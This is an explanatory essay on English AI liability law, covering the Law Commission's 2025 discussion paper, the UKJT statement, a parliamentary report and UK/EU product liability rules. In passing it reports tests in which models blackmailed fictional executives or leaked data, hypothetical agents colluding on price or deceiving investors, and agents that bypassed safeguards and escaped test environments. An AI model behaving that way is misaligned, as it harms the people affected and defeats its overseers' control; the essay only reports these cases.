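# The Law Commission's 2025 paper on AI and the law: responses, and how EU and UK liability rules compare

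## What the Law Commission said about gaps in liability for AI

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law*, published on 31 July 2025, is a discussion paper on the legal problems that artificial intelligence (AI) may create in England and Wales. A central concern is the "liability gap", where an AI system causes harm but no human or company is legally liable for it. Nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system because it lacks legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties and to bring or face legal proceedings in one's own name. Anyone it injures must therefore find a person, company or public authority that is liable for the harm. The Commission worried that there may sometimes be no such party as AI systems come to act with less human direction.

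According to its *About us* page, the Law Commission is an independent statutory body that keeps the law of England and Wales under review and recommends reforms to the government. It cannot change the law itself. Its recommendations normally follow research and a public consultation, but *AI and the Law* contains neither proposals for reform nor consultation questions. The Commission kept the paper general so that a wide audience could follow the issues, and as a step towards identifying the areas of law most in need of change. In the news release *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, its chair, Sir Peter Fraser, spoke of future reform only "where it is required". A practical reason to raise the subject early was that legal uncertainty can make insurance hard to obtain, which may stop projects from starting. People harmed by an uninsured system may also have to rely on publicly funded help.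 AI had already come up in the Commission's work on automated vehicles, and a review of product liability was pending.

The central team was Laura Burgoyne, the team manager; Michael Workman, the lead lawyer, on secondment from the law firm Steptoe; and Saiba Ahuja, a research assistant. Professor Sarah Green, who had been Commissioner for Commercial and Common Law since 2020, left in September 2024, ten months before publication, and the paper does not mention her. According to the Law Commission, David Hertzell then led the commercial and common law team on an interim basis. Professor Solène Rowan became Commissioner on 8 September 2025 and held the post when the Commission opened its consultation on product liability in October 2026.

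### Negligence and product liability

Much of the argument depends on the difference between two kinds of liability. In negligence, a person is liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, if they owed the injured person a duty of care. The claimant has to prove the duty, the breach, and that the breach caused the harm, all on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not).

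Strict liability does not depend on proof of fault, so a defendant who took every care may still have to pay. Product liability makes producers, and some others in the supply chain, strictly liable for harm caused by defective products. Under the UK's rules, in Part 1 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987, consumers can claim for personal injury and certain property damage without proving fault, according to the Law Commission's *Product liability* project page. They do have to prove a defect, meaning that the product was not as safe as people are entitled to expect. The court therefore examines the product rather than the defendant's conduct, which it would examine in a negligence case.

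### Autonomy, causation and the domestic robot

The Law Commission traced the risk of liability gaps to the autonomy and adaptiveness of modern AI. Autonomy is the ability to complete objectives with little or no human input, control or oversight, and adaptiveness is the ability to learn and so change outputs over time. Older "rule-based" programs had little of either, because developers wrote the rules and the same input produced the same output. Machine-learning systems acquire their behaviour from data, and even their developers may not anticipate it. In one match, AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, made a move that expert observers thought unwise but that later proved good.

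The Commission imagined two competing companies whose AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf, collude on price without either company knowing. It also cited tests by the developer Anthropic in which some of sixteen leading models blackmailed fictional executives or leaked confidential information, even when expressly instructed not to.

Such behaviour makes the legal tests of causation harder to apply. A claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. If nobody knows why a system produced an output, it may be hard to show that different training or a different decision about deployment would have prevented it. A defendant may also argue that the output was an intervening cause, an unconnected event that breaks the chain between conduct and harm. Finally, the harm must have been a reasonably foreseeable consequence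 of the defendant's conduct. The Commission applied this last requirement to its main example.

A company sells consumers a domestic robot that cleans and does minor maintenance without human direction or oversight. One express purpose of its AI system is to identify people and avoid harming them. The makers have tested the robot thoroughly and followed all applicable standards and regulations, and it has never hurt anyone in an enormous number of tests. Then one of the robots injures an infant while cleaning a home, and nobody knows why. The system may have mistaken the infant for rubbish, or it may have determined that stopping the infant from making a mess would keep the home cleaner.

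The makers of a robot that hurt an infant could argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm. If a court agreed, there might be no one liable. But the defence is weaker than it looks, because in negligence even a very small risk can be reasonably foreseeable, and the exact way the harm happened need not be. The harm only has to fit the description of a foreseeable risk of the activity. A court could find it foreseeable that a robot moving around the same rooms as an infant might hurt the infant in some way, even if the court never learned what went wrong in the software.

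Even if the infant's family won this point, their claim could still fail, because negligence also requires a breach of duty. Makers who took all reasonable precautions against a foreseeable risk may not have breached their duty. On these facts, the makers' best evidence of reasonable care is their thorough testing, which is also why the accident is so surprising.

The Commission did not resolve a difficulty with foreseeability. If AI systems are known to be unpredictable, every harm they cause may count as reasonably foreseeable, however unlikely the particular accident. As the Commission put it, "with AI, unexpected outcomes are expected". The foreseeability test would then exclude very few claims, and most would depend on breach, meaning whether the developer took the precautions a court expects of a reasonable developer.

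The Commission tested the robot example under negligence only. Because a robot is a physical product, the family could also claim under the 1987 Act. That claim would not fail merely because the makers had been careful, although the family would have to prove a defect without knowing what caused the accident. The example therefore shows a possible gap in negligence, but not necessarily in the law as a whole.

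The Law Commission wrote that AI's autonomy and adaptiveness can create liability gaps but do not always do so, and that it is difficult to say in advance where gaps will arise. Not every gap is a defect in the law, since some harms that people and companies cause today carry no civil liability, and only certain conduct is criminal. For the Commission, the question was whether a gap is unsatisfactory given the purposes for which the law imposes liability.

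### False statements that nobody knew of

Most criminal offences, and some private claims, require a particular state of mind, such as knowledge or intent. That state of mind must belong to a person or company, and an AI system is neither. Section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, for instance, covers people who knowingly or recklessly make false statements to induce others into certain agreements. The Law Commission imagined a company that lets an AI system handle all its communications with investors. The system learns that false statements about the company's products are more likely to win agreements, and it writes and sends them with no human check and without any employee knowing.

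The prosecution would struggle to prove that the company knew the statements were false, because nobody there read them. To prove recklessness, it would have to show that the company was aware of a risk of false statements and took that risk unreasonably. The company knew that the system was making statements, but not which ones, and it might argue that the risk seemed remote given how the developers had trained the system. If the prosecution could prove neither knowledge nor recklessness, there would be no criminal liability, even though the false statements had led investors to enter agreements.

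Recklessness may be a better route for prosecutors than this suggests. Elsewhere in the paper, the Commission said AI systems are well known to "hallucinate", or present false information as true. A company that let such a system write to investors unchecked would have some trouble denying that it knew of the risk, and the dispute would then be about whether taking that risk was reasonable. The Commission also noted that one academic, M. Dsouza, thinks the criminal law can cope with AI at least in the medium term.

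### Long supply chains and opacity

There are often several possible defendants, because different organisations may collect the data, train the model, adapt it, build the surrounding software and use the result. The Law Commission gave the example of a healthcare provider that commissions a diagnostic system. The contractor takes a foundation model, a large general model that other firms can adapt, and trains it further for diagnosis. A specialist firm helps prepare the data, and a software developer may supply the rest of the program.

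If the system harms a patient, the provider probably owed that patient a duty of care. But a provider that used the system as intended and otherwise acted reasonably may not have been negligent. The fault may lie further up the supply chain, where it is less clear who owes the patient a duty. Courts consider how close a defendant was to the victim and how much power it had to prevent the harm, and here these two factors may conflict. The provider could stop using the system at any time but had little control over its design. The firm that prepared the data had no contact with the patient but may have significantly influenced the output.

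Long supply chains existed before AI. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the case of the snail in the ginger beer bottle, the producer, not the retailer, was liable in negligence. The product liability rules of the 1980s went further, partly to place responsibility on those best able to reduce the harm and insure against it. In an endnote, however, the Commission doubted that the 1987 Act applies to software, and thought it unlikely that the producer of a software-only AI system could currently face product liability. The diagnostic system is therefore a harder case than the robot, because if it is software alone, the patient may have no strict liability claim when negligence fails.

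Even after suing the right defendant, a claimant may need to prove why the system produced its output. The Commission called the difficulty of finding this out "opacity" and gave two causes. The first is commercial secrecy. In *State v Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin offender challenged a sentence that rested partly on a risk score from COMPAS, a program whose method was a trade secret. The state's Supreme Court rejected the challenge, partly because the score had not been the only factor in the sentence. The second cause is technical and remains even after disclosure, because modern models are mathematical functions so large that experts with full access may be unable to explain a given output. The model's own explanation of its output is not reliable either. An injured person therefore needs expensive expert evidence, and the experts may not be able to get the data they need.

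The Commission acknowledged that some commentators see a double standard here, since nobody explains a human decision by inspecting neurons. But a human decision-maker can at least answer questions about the decision. That matters especially in public law, where authorities must take account of relevant factors and ignore irrelevant ones, and must sometimes give adequate reasons. The Commission also discussed training data, which raises problems of copyright, data protection and bias.

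### How far people may rely on AI

Another problem is deciding what people who use AI are required to do. The Law Commission found this easy to answer for lawyers. Several lawyers have cited cases that an AI system had invented, and since citations are not difficult to check, failing to check them may amount to professional negligence or even contempt of court.

Medicine is less straightforward. Suppose that an AI system diagnoses a tumour and recommends chemotherapy, but the doctor disagrees. The Commission cited a study of chest X-rays in which an AI system working alone diagnosed 92 per cent of cases accurately, against 74 per cent for radiologists alone and 72 per cent for radiologists with AI assistance. If the system is more accurate than the doctor, a doctor who overrules it and turns out to be wrong might be in breach of duty. A doctor who follows it may have no way of knowing its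 limitations. The developers may have tested the system fully and still missed a bias in the data. As in the robot case, the patient could then be harmed even though everyone involved acted reasonably. The Commission also left open whether courts, regulators or Parliament should settle the duties of users.

### Legal personality for AI

The Law Commission's last option, which it called "perhaps radical", was to grant AI systems legal personality. This would allow an AI system to be a defendant, which it currently cannot be. Legal Futures put the option in its headline, *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*. Legal systems create legal personality, and the rights and duties it carries can differ from one kind of legal person to another. Companies have it, and so, in some form, do temples in India and a river in New Zealand.

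The Commission wrote that granting AI systems legal personality could fill the liability gaps and encourage innovation by separating developers from liability for their systems. It might also give the systems themselves an incentive to develop safely. The Commission's arguments against were the risk that developers would use AI systems as "liability shields" to escape reasonable accountability, and the complexity of letting an AI system hold money and other assets. Without assets, a judgment against the system would be worth little. The innovation argument and the concern about shields rest on the same effect, because protecting developers from liability also leaves an injured person with one fewer solvent defendant.

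The Commission did not recommend granting AI systems legal personality. In mid-2025 it thought it unclear that any system was advanced enough to warrant this, though it expected the option to attract more attention as the technology progressed. Lawmakers would have to draw a line somewhere between a spam filter and a highly autonomous agent, and theorists have suggested autonomy, awareness and intentionality as criteria. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether AI systems should have owners, as companies have shareholders, and whether those owners should have limited liability. In English law, limited liability comes with requirements to register, file annual accounts and disclose who is in control.

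Legal personality would also not be enough by itself to decide a case like the infant's. If the robot owed a duty to take reasonable care, a court would need a standard to judge it by, and the Commission doubted whether a reasonable human is the right comparison for a machine that may be better than people at some things and worse at others.

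## How lawyers, scholars and official bodies responded

*AI and the Law* contained no consultation questions, so there was no set form for replies. In the weeks after it came out, law firms and the legal press mostly described what it said. *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI and the law*, a note by the law firm Wiggin, summarises the paper clearly but makes no argument of its own. A few other writers added questions or doubts. More detailed work on the same problem came in 2026 from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group of legal and technology experts backed by the Ministry of Justice, and from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. Both were working on their own projects rather than replying to the Commission.

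### Legal personality

The legal press led with legal personality, although the Commission discussed it only in the last pages of its paper. Legal Futures put it in the headline, as did Artificial Lawyer (*Should AI Be Granted ‘Legal Personality’?*), Legal Cheek (*Should AI be given legal personhood?*) and New Law Journal (*Artificial intelligence*, 6 August 2025). New Law Journal noted that the commissioners only "conclude" with the idea, and Legal Cheek also reported the liability gaps and the worry about insurance.

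None of these outlets took a firm side. Artificial Lawyer came closest, writing that using legal personality to settle who is liable "makes a lot of sense". But it also asked whether law firms, which currently answer for their work whatever software they use, could blame the AI system for a badly drafted contract, and whether the companies that sell such systems would want that risk. The firm would probably still be liable to its client, because a promise to do the work with reasonable care binds the firm whoever or whatever does the drafting. The danger of a "liability shield" is greater for people who have no contract with anyone involved.

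In *Should AI be given legal personality?*, written for the law firm Burges Salmon, Whittaker set out the arguments on both sides without choosing between them. He wondered whether the House of Lords or a government consultation on an AI bill would take up the question. The UKJT, whose expert group included Whittaker, did not take it up and started from the premise that AI has no legal personality in English law. The law firm HSF Kramer noted that the UKJT's January 2026 draft did not specifically refer to the Commission's suggestion.

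Under the rule of vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. An AI system cannot commit a legal wrong, so the rule covers an employee who uses AI carelessly but not the output of the system itself. A company that replaces an employee with an AI system may therefore escape this no-fault liability, even if the system makes the same mistakes.

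### The UKJT's view that existing law can cope

The UKJT published its final *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* on 7 July 2026, after consulting on the draft in January and February. According to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls, chairs the UKJT, whose task is to promote the use of English law to govern new technology. That task gives it some interest in finding English law adequate. The UKJT explains the law without proposing reforms, and its statement does not bind the courts.

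The UKJT did, however, have links to the Law Commission. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* in consultation with a group that included Michael Workman, the lead lawyer on the discussion paper, and Professor Sarah Green, the former Law Commissioner. The group also included Professors Ryan Abbott and Peter Wills.

The UKJT concluded that English law can largely deal with AI harm without a special liability regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Its question was narrower than the Commission's. According to Bristows' *Can AI be sued?*, the draft covered non-deliberate harm in private law and left out criminal and public law. The UKJT defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous", meaning that nobody has determined its outputs in advance. It also considered adaptiveness,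 the other feature that worried the Commission, but decided that any legal problems adaptiveness caused would already arise from autonomy.

The UKJT expected contracts to settle most disputes between the companies in an AI supply chain. If a developer warrants that its system will reach a certain accuracy and the system falls short, the developer is in breach, however careful it was. Where no contract covers the harm, the main claim is in negligence, and the UKJT saw no conceptual reason why the ordinary principles of negligence should not apply. For instance, a radiologist owes the patient a duty of care whether or not they use AI.

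A duty is less certain further up the supply chain. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains the UKJT's reasoning. The developer of a narrow tool for reading scans may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to detect. The developer of a foundation model is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, because a general model has so many uses that a claimant may be unable to show that a particular one was foreseeable. But many people ask general chatbots about their health, for example, and a developer would have trouble calling that use unforeseeable.

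The UKJT also partly addressed the Commission's diagnostic system example, in which a healthcare provider that acted reasonably might not be liable for a fault further up the chain. A hospital owes its patients a "non-delegable" duty, meaning it cannot pass responsibility for their safety to a contractor. An NHS Trust could therefore be liable for a fault in another company's diagnostic tool even if it took all reasonable steps. It would then have to seek a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) lists non-delegable duties among the subjects the UKJT expanded on after its consultation.

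This gives the patient a defendant who is easy to reach and able to pay. But only certain relationships carry such a duty, including those between hospital and patient and between employer and employee. A court would also normally need to find that someone in the chain had been careless, so the claim could still fail if the developer had taken every reasonable precaution too.

The Commission had left open what users of AI must do. For professionals, the UKJT applied the usual test of whether a reasonable body of the profession would have acted the same way. Professionals who fail to investigate a new system before using it, or to oversee its outputs, are likely to be in breach of duty. They may also be negligent for not using AI, as when a radiologist misses a cancer that an available system could have detected. But some systems are so opaque that they are very hard to check properly. HSF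 Kramer reported that a court might then accept a limit on what the professional could reasonably check, or might decide that the professional should not have used the system at all. These two decisions would have opposite results for the patient, and the UKJT left the choice between them to the facts of each case.

The UKJT saw more room for liability for false statements than the Commission had, but it was considering civil claims, whereas the Commission's investor example concerned a criminal offence. The civil wrong of deceit requires a person who knew that a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. According to A&O Shearman, the UKJT thought that nobody needed to have reviewed the particular statement, as long as people were sufficiently involved in setting the system's parameters or objectives, or in deploying it. For careless statements, a court is likely to focus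 on the business that presents the chatbot as communicating with its authority. A Canadian court has held an airline liable for false statements by its website's chatbot, but there is no English authority yet.

None of this helps a person injured by a system that everyone handled with care. According to HSF Kramer's summary, the UKJT held that without negligence or a contractual promise, whoever suffers the loss must bear it. The exception is AI built into a physical product, to which the Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies. If the makers of the domestic robot that injured an infant had taken all reasonable care, both the UKJT and the Commission would therefore find them not liable in negligence. The Commission would call this a possible liability gap, whereas the UKJT treated it as the general position in English law.

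### Missing evidence and the Fairchild approach

The UKJT was also more optimistic than the Commission about opacity. HSF Kramer explained that the draft distinguished between two reasons why a claimant might be unable to prove what caused an output.

In some cases evidence is missing because someone destroyed it or never collected it. Without logs, for example, nobody may be able to work out how a system would have behaved with better training or stricter safeguards. A court can then draw inferences against a defendant who should have kept the records. Bristows described this as taking a "benevolent" approach to the claimant's evidence and a more critical one to the defendant's, and said the court might also shift the burden of proof on particular facts. Experts could also run simulations, changing the inputs or safeguards and comparing the results. This is easier with software than with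 most accidents, but a claimant would need access to the system.

In other cases even complete records would not help, because the model itself is opaque. For these cases, the UKJT pointed to *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services*, a 2002 House of Lords decision. Workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, after more than one employer negligently exposed them to asbestos. Scientists could not tell whose asbestos had caused the disease, so no worker could prove that it would not have developed "but for" a particular employer's negligence. The court held that it was enough to prove that each employer had materially increased the risk. By analogy, someone harmed by an AI system might argue that careless testing materially increased the risk of the harmful output, without proving that careful testing would have prevented it.

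The analogy would not help every claimant. According to A&O Shearman, courts have not applied the *Fairchild* approach outside personal injury, although the UKJT noted an argument for extending it. A company that lost money through a bad AI forecast might therefore not be able to use it. *Fairchild* also relaxed only the proof of causation. The employers in that case had all breached their duties, so the approach would not help a claimant who cannot show that the developer was careless.

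The UKJT also considered whether behaviour that a system learned for itself might break the chain of causation between the developer and the harm. According to HSF Kramer, the UKJT expected courts to be slow to accept this defence, because policy tends to favour finding a person or company liable where harm has occurred.

In Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts*, the lawyer David McIlwaine suggested that courts might develop evidentiary presumptions for the special problems of causation. He also expected AI to be well established in business before judges considered these questions. Courts can develop the common law only when someone brings a case, so the first claimants would have to pay for expert evidence without knowing whether a court would relax the rules for them.

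### Criticisms of the UKJT statement

The UKJT was less confident about AI agents that receive a broad task and carry out the steps with little human input. A&O Shearman reported that the UKJT acknowledged courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless tort law (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence) develops. Pinsent Masons interpreted the same statement differently in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, saying that the more a system can do without people, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does autonomously.

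The two readings may be compatible. As users lose control over a system, its developer becomes the more obvious defendant, but a judge would still need a legal basis for holding the developer liable. The problem is no longer remote. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that AI agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards.

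A&O Shearman found some of the UKJT's other conclusions surprising, including that an application developer may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care if it has issued software updates to deal with risks. This could discourage developers from making their products safer. The firm accepted that *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023) provided authority for the UKJT's view. In that case, the Court of Appeal thought it arguable that developers who actively updated cryptocurrency software owed duties to its owners. The firm also thought this effect would probably be outweighed, since failing to issue an update could itself be a breach of duty and would make harm more likely.

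A&O Shearman was less persuaded by the UKJT's comparison between a developer of general-purpose AI and a knife manufacturer, who knows that some buyers may commit violent crimes but is not responsible for them. The UKJT thought it "not impossible" that a developer could be liable for creating a source of danger by releasing a model without suitable safeguards, but expected such cases to be rare. The firm replied that misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread damage than a knife. It cited *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal accepted that a shipbroker arguably owed a duty after selling a ship for scrap, knowing that it would probably go to a dangerous breaking yard in Bangladesh. But the firm agreed that AI developers would seldom owe such a duty, because English courts are reluctant to recognise duties to an indefinite class of people.

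A&O Shearman also described a "squeezed middle" of application developers, which typically build products on another company's foundation model and sell them to businesses. If a product causes harm, its developer is a more likely defendant in negligence than the company that made the model. The application developer can try to limit its liability in contracts with customers and obtain protection in its contract with the model's developer. Without that protection, it bears any liability it failed to exclude in its customer contracts. The UKJT's reliance on contract therefore works best for companies with enough bargaining power to negotiate. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* similarly noted that how negotiations work in practice is a different issue, and referred readers to *Risky Business*, a report linked to the Ada Lovelace Institute.

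In Solicitors Journal's *AI liability clarified but gaps remain*, Brett Dixon, vice president of the Law Society of England and Wales, supported the UKJT's work to clarify the law. But the article also said that some areas remain uncertain and need government intervention.

### Who should bear the loss

The UKJT mostly examined who bears the loss under existing law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, made an argument about who ought to be responsible. The committee, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, opened its inquiry in July 2025, the month the Commission published its paper. It devoted one evidence session to the liability and accountability of AI systems. Its special adviser was Karen Yeung, a professor of law and computer science at the University of Birmingham.

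The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that powerful technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, which often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify risks or prevent harm. In its news release *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee added that UK law applies to AI mainly at the point of deployment, which leaves responsibility with users rather than designers.

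The UKJT's description of negligence law fits this diagnosis. If foundation model developers seldom owe a duty of care for how others use their models, claims will tend to fall on companies further down the supply chain. The committee wanted Parliament to change this, while the UKJT took no position on whether it should. The two bodies' subjects overlapped only partly, because the committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and the right to an effective remedy, and negligence is often the wrong kind of claim for these.

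The committee called for an AI bill and a single independent regulator. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counted 20 formal recommendations, including a duty of due diligence on everyone who designs, develops or deploys a high-risk system. The duty would vary with each party's role and the seriousness of the risk. This seems sensible because a developer can change the model, while a hospital or employer decides whether to use it and how closely to supervise it. High-risk systems would also need approval before anyone could supply or deploy them.

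Such duties are mainly meant to prevent harm. They would not necessarily give an injured person a right to compensation unless the legislation let individuals sue for a breach or courts used the duties to judge whether a developer had been negligent.

A government witness told a UK parliamentary committee that existing liability legislation applies to AI in the same way as to older statistical methods. That is legally correct, but it does not address the complaint that deployers have less control over a system than its developers do.

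The government's formal response was due by 14 November 2026. A joint letter to the prime minister, reproduced on 1 December in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), complained that none had appeared. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* also reported that the deadline had passed "with no commitments". The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had listed inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, and suggested that a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm might be part of the solution.

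### Advice to businesses

Law firms, writing for business clients, focused on how companies could protect themselves under existing law. In *Regulating artificial intelligence* (2025), published eight days after the discussion paper, Hill Dickinson advised companies that buy AI tools or bring them to market to review their contracts. The firm expected more demand for clauses on AI use, transparency and the allocation of liability, with buyers wanting protection against AI errors and assurances about the data behind a system. After the UKJT published its draft, McIlwaine similarly advised businesses to address these risks at the start of a relationship through warranties, liability terms and exclusions. A&O Shearman also recommended record-keeping, human oversight and disclaimers on chatbots.

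These measures mostly determine which company pays. The infant injured by a robot has no contract with the robot's makers, and a business cannot use a contract term or notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. Better records could help an injured person prove a claim, but a company might keep them mainly to defend itself.

Insurance received less attention, although the Commission had warned that legal uncertainty could make cover hard to obtain. Hill Dickinson mentioned insurance only as a sector in which biased data creates risks. Airmic (2025), the association for risk managers, summarised the discussion paper for its members on 14 October but gave them no advice on contracts or cover.

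## Liability for defective software in the UK and the EU

The domestic robot that injured an infant is a physical product, so the Consumer Protection Act 1987 (CPA 1987) applies to it. If the same AI were supplied as a download, strict liability would depend on which country's law applies and when the product reached the market.

The CPA 1987 implemented the EU's first Product Liability Directive, of 1985, in the UK, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. The EU has since replaced that directive with Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the 2024 Directive), which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Great Britain kept the old rules when the UK left the EU. The Law Commission opened a consultation on changing them on 8 October 2026, and its proposals are still provisional.

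| | CPA 1987 | 2024 Directive | 2026 consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Goods and electricity, including components; probably not software alone | Movable things, electricity, digital manufacturing files and software | Would add software and AI systems, however supplied, and design features of online platforms |
| Who can be sued | Producer, own-brand seller, importer into the UK; a supplier who fails to identify them | Manufacturer (including a software developer), component maker, anyone who substantially modifies the product; for products from outside the EU, also the importer, authorised representative or fulfilment provider; sometimes a distributor or online platform | Would add fulfilment providers, online marketplaces and UK authorised representatives |
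| Defect | Less safe than people generally are entitled to expect | Less safe than a person is entitled to expect or than the law requires; factors include learning after sale and cybersecurity | A clearer, more structured test |
| Proof | Claimant proves defect, damage and causation | The same, helped by disclosure and by presumptions of defect and causation | Presumption of defect and a risk-sharing mechanism where evidential difficulties are exceptional |
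| Losses | Death, personal injury, damage to private property above £275 | Death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property not used only for work, non-professional data | New framework for psychiatric harm; adds mixed-use property and data |
| Defences | Include development risks | Similar, but narrower for makers who keep control of a product through updates | Existing defences, updated for digital products |
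| Expiry | Three years from knowledge; ten years from supply | Three years from knowledge; ten years from marketing, 25 for latent injury; restarts after substantial modification | Long-stop restarts after a producer's substantial modification; 25 years for latent harm |

The proposals would bring UK law close to EU law on most of these points. The law firm Freshfields wrote before the review began that such alignment would not be a surprise.

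### Software as a product

The CPA 1987 applies to "goods", a word Parliament chose when most programs came on a disk. In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers* (1996), a judge in the Court of Appeal said that a disk carrying a program was goods but the program by itself was not. The case was about the law of sale and his remark did not bind later courts, but it shows why lawyers doubt that the Act covers a download. The UKJT read the Act the same way. Strict liability for identical code can therefore depend on how the customer received it.

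The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) included a review of whether to extend the definition of a product to intangible software. The Commission now proposes to do so, and to treat a product as supplied whether it comes in a box or by download. Under the EU's 2024 Directive, software is a product even if the customer only uses it online, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Information is not a product, so the Directive does not cover an e-book that gives bad advice.

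The Commission would go further than the Directive's express wording by naming the design features of social media and other platforms as products. Courts in the United States have had to decide case by case whether such things are products. In the abstract of an article, posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University reports that the same online gambling application was a product in one state but not in another. With a statutory definition, British claimants would not have to argue that a design feature is a product, but they would still have to show that it was defective and had caused a loss that the law recognises.

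Widening the definition of "product" would not help claimants much unless they could also sue more kinds of defendant. If a robot is made abroad, the family can sue the company that imported it into the UK, but software downloaded from a foreign server may have no importer. The Commission's new categories of defendant would matter most in such cases, because a British family could sue a UK representative or an online marketplace instead of a developer abroad. Under the Directive, an online platform is liable only if a consumer has reason to think that the platform itself, or a trader under its control, is supplying the product, and the platform then fails to identify a responsible company within a month.

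### What the claimant must prove

Under the CPA 1987 the claimant has to prove the defect and the causal link, and the Act does not ease that burden. In *Hastings v Finsbury Orthopaedics* (2022), for example, the Supreme Court rejected a claim over a metal-on-metal hip replacement. Although there was general professional concern about hips of that kind, the patient had not proved that his was less safe than people were entitled to expect. Hausfeld, a law firm that acts for claimants, told the Law Commission in an earlier consultation that claims under the Act had run into many difficulties and that very few had reached trial. The resulting lack of precedent makes further claims riskier.

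The 2024 Directive keeps the same starting point but adds help for claimants in stages, beginning with disclosure under Article 9. A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which is useful when it consists of large volumes of logs. Defendants can obtain evidence from claimants in a similar way.

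Article 10 then requires the court to presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered.
- The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. A glass bottle that explodes in normal use is the standard example.

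Once the defect is established, the court separately presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.

Article 10 also covers claimants who get full disclosure but still cannot explain what happened. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulties in proving them, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. The recitals to the Directive give the example of a claimant who could prove the causal link only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions. Weightmans, another law firm, expected this part of the Directive to cause insurers and defendants the most angst.

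How much the last rule adds depends on what "likely" means. In English law a claimant already proves a defect by showing that it is more likely than not. If "likely" means the same thing, the rule adds little for a claimant who can satisfy it. It would help claimants more in countries where judges normally require something closer to certainty, or if courts accept a lower degree of likelihood.

The Law Commission proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect, together with a "risk-sharing mechanism", in cases of "exceptional evidential difficulties". Its list of key proposals does not set out how the risk would be shared. The phrase suggests some departure from the usual all-or-nothing rule, under which a claimant recovers in full if their case is more likely than not to be true, and otherwise recovers nothing.

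The Law Commission's list has a presumption of defect but, unlike the Directive, none of causation. Its term "exceptional" also sounds narrower than the Directive's "excessive". Modern AI systems are ordinarily opaque. If most claimants injured by AI face the same difficulty, a defendant could argue that it is not exceptional, and the presumption would then not help the claimants who most need it.

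The list also has no equivalent of Article 9. England has less need of one than many EU countries, because parties to English litigation already have to disclose documents that damage their own case, and a court may draw inferences against a party that withholds them. Under the Directive, the consequence is fixed, and a company that withholds its test records must then prove that its product was safe.

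### The robot and the download

Under the CPA 1987, the parents would sue the robot's producer in the infant's name. They would have to prove that the robot was defective and that it caused the injury. Camera footage or a witness might establish causation. They would not have to find the faulty line of code. In *Ide v ATB Sales* (2008), where a mountain bike's handlebar broke, the Court of Appeal held that the rider did not need to prove how the defect had come about.

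But the handlebar had broken, whereas the robot may have been working perfectly. Every robot of that model presumably runs the same software, so a court that called this one defective would probably be calling all of them defective, although none had hurt anyone in an enormous number of tests. The makers could cite *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), in which the High Court stressed that safety is relative and that no product is completely safe. The parents' best answer is the marketing, which the Act makes relevant. People who buy a robot designed to identify human beings and avoid harming them are surely entitled to expect that it will not treat a child as rubbish.

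Under the 2024 Directive, the parents would first ask for the robot's logs, the test results and any reports of similar incidents. If the makers refused to comply with a court order to disclose these, the court would presume a defect. If they complied but the records did not explain what happened, the parents could argue that hurting an infant during ordinary cleaning is an obvious malfunction. The makers might reply that the system did what they had trained it to do and reached a bad result, which would be an unusual defence but a possible one. The parents could then rely on the rule on excessive difficulties, but they would still have to show that a defect was likely, and the clean test record would count against them.

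Under the Commission's proposals, the parents would again have a product on which to base a claim and a producer to sue. They could rely on the presumption of defect if a court accepted that their difficulties were exceptional.

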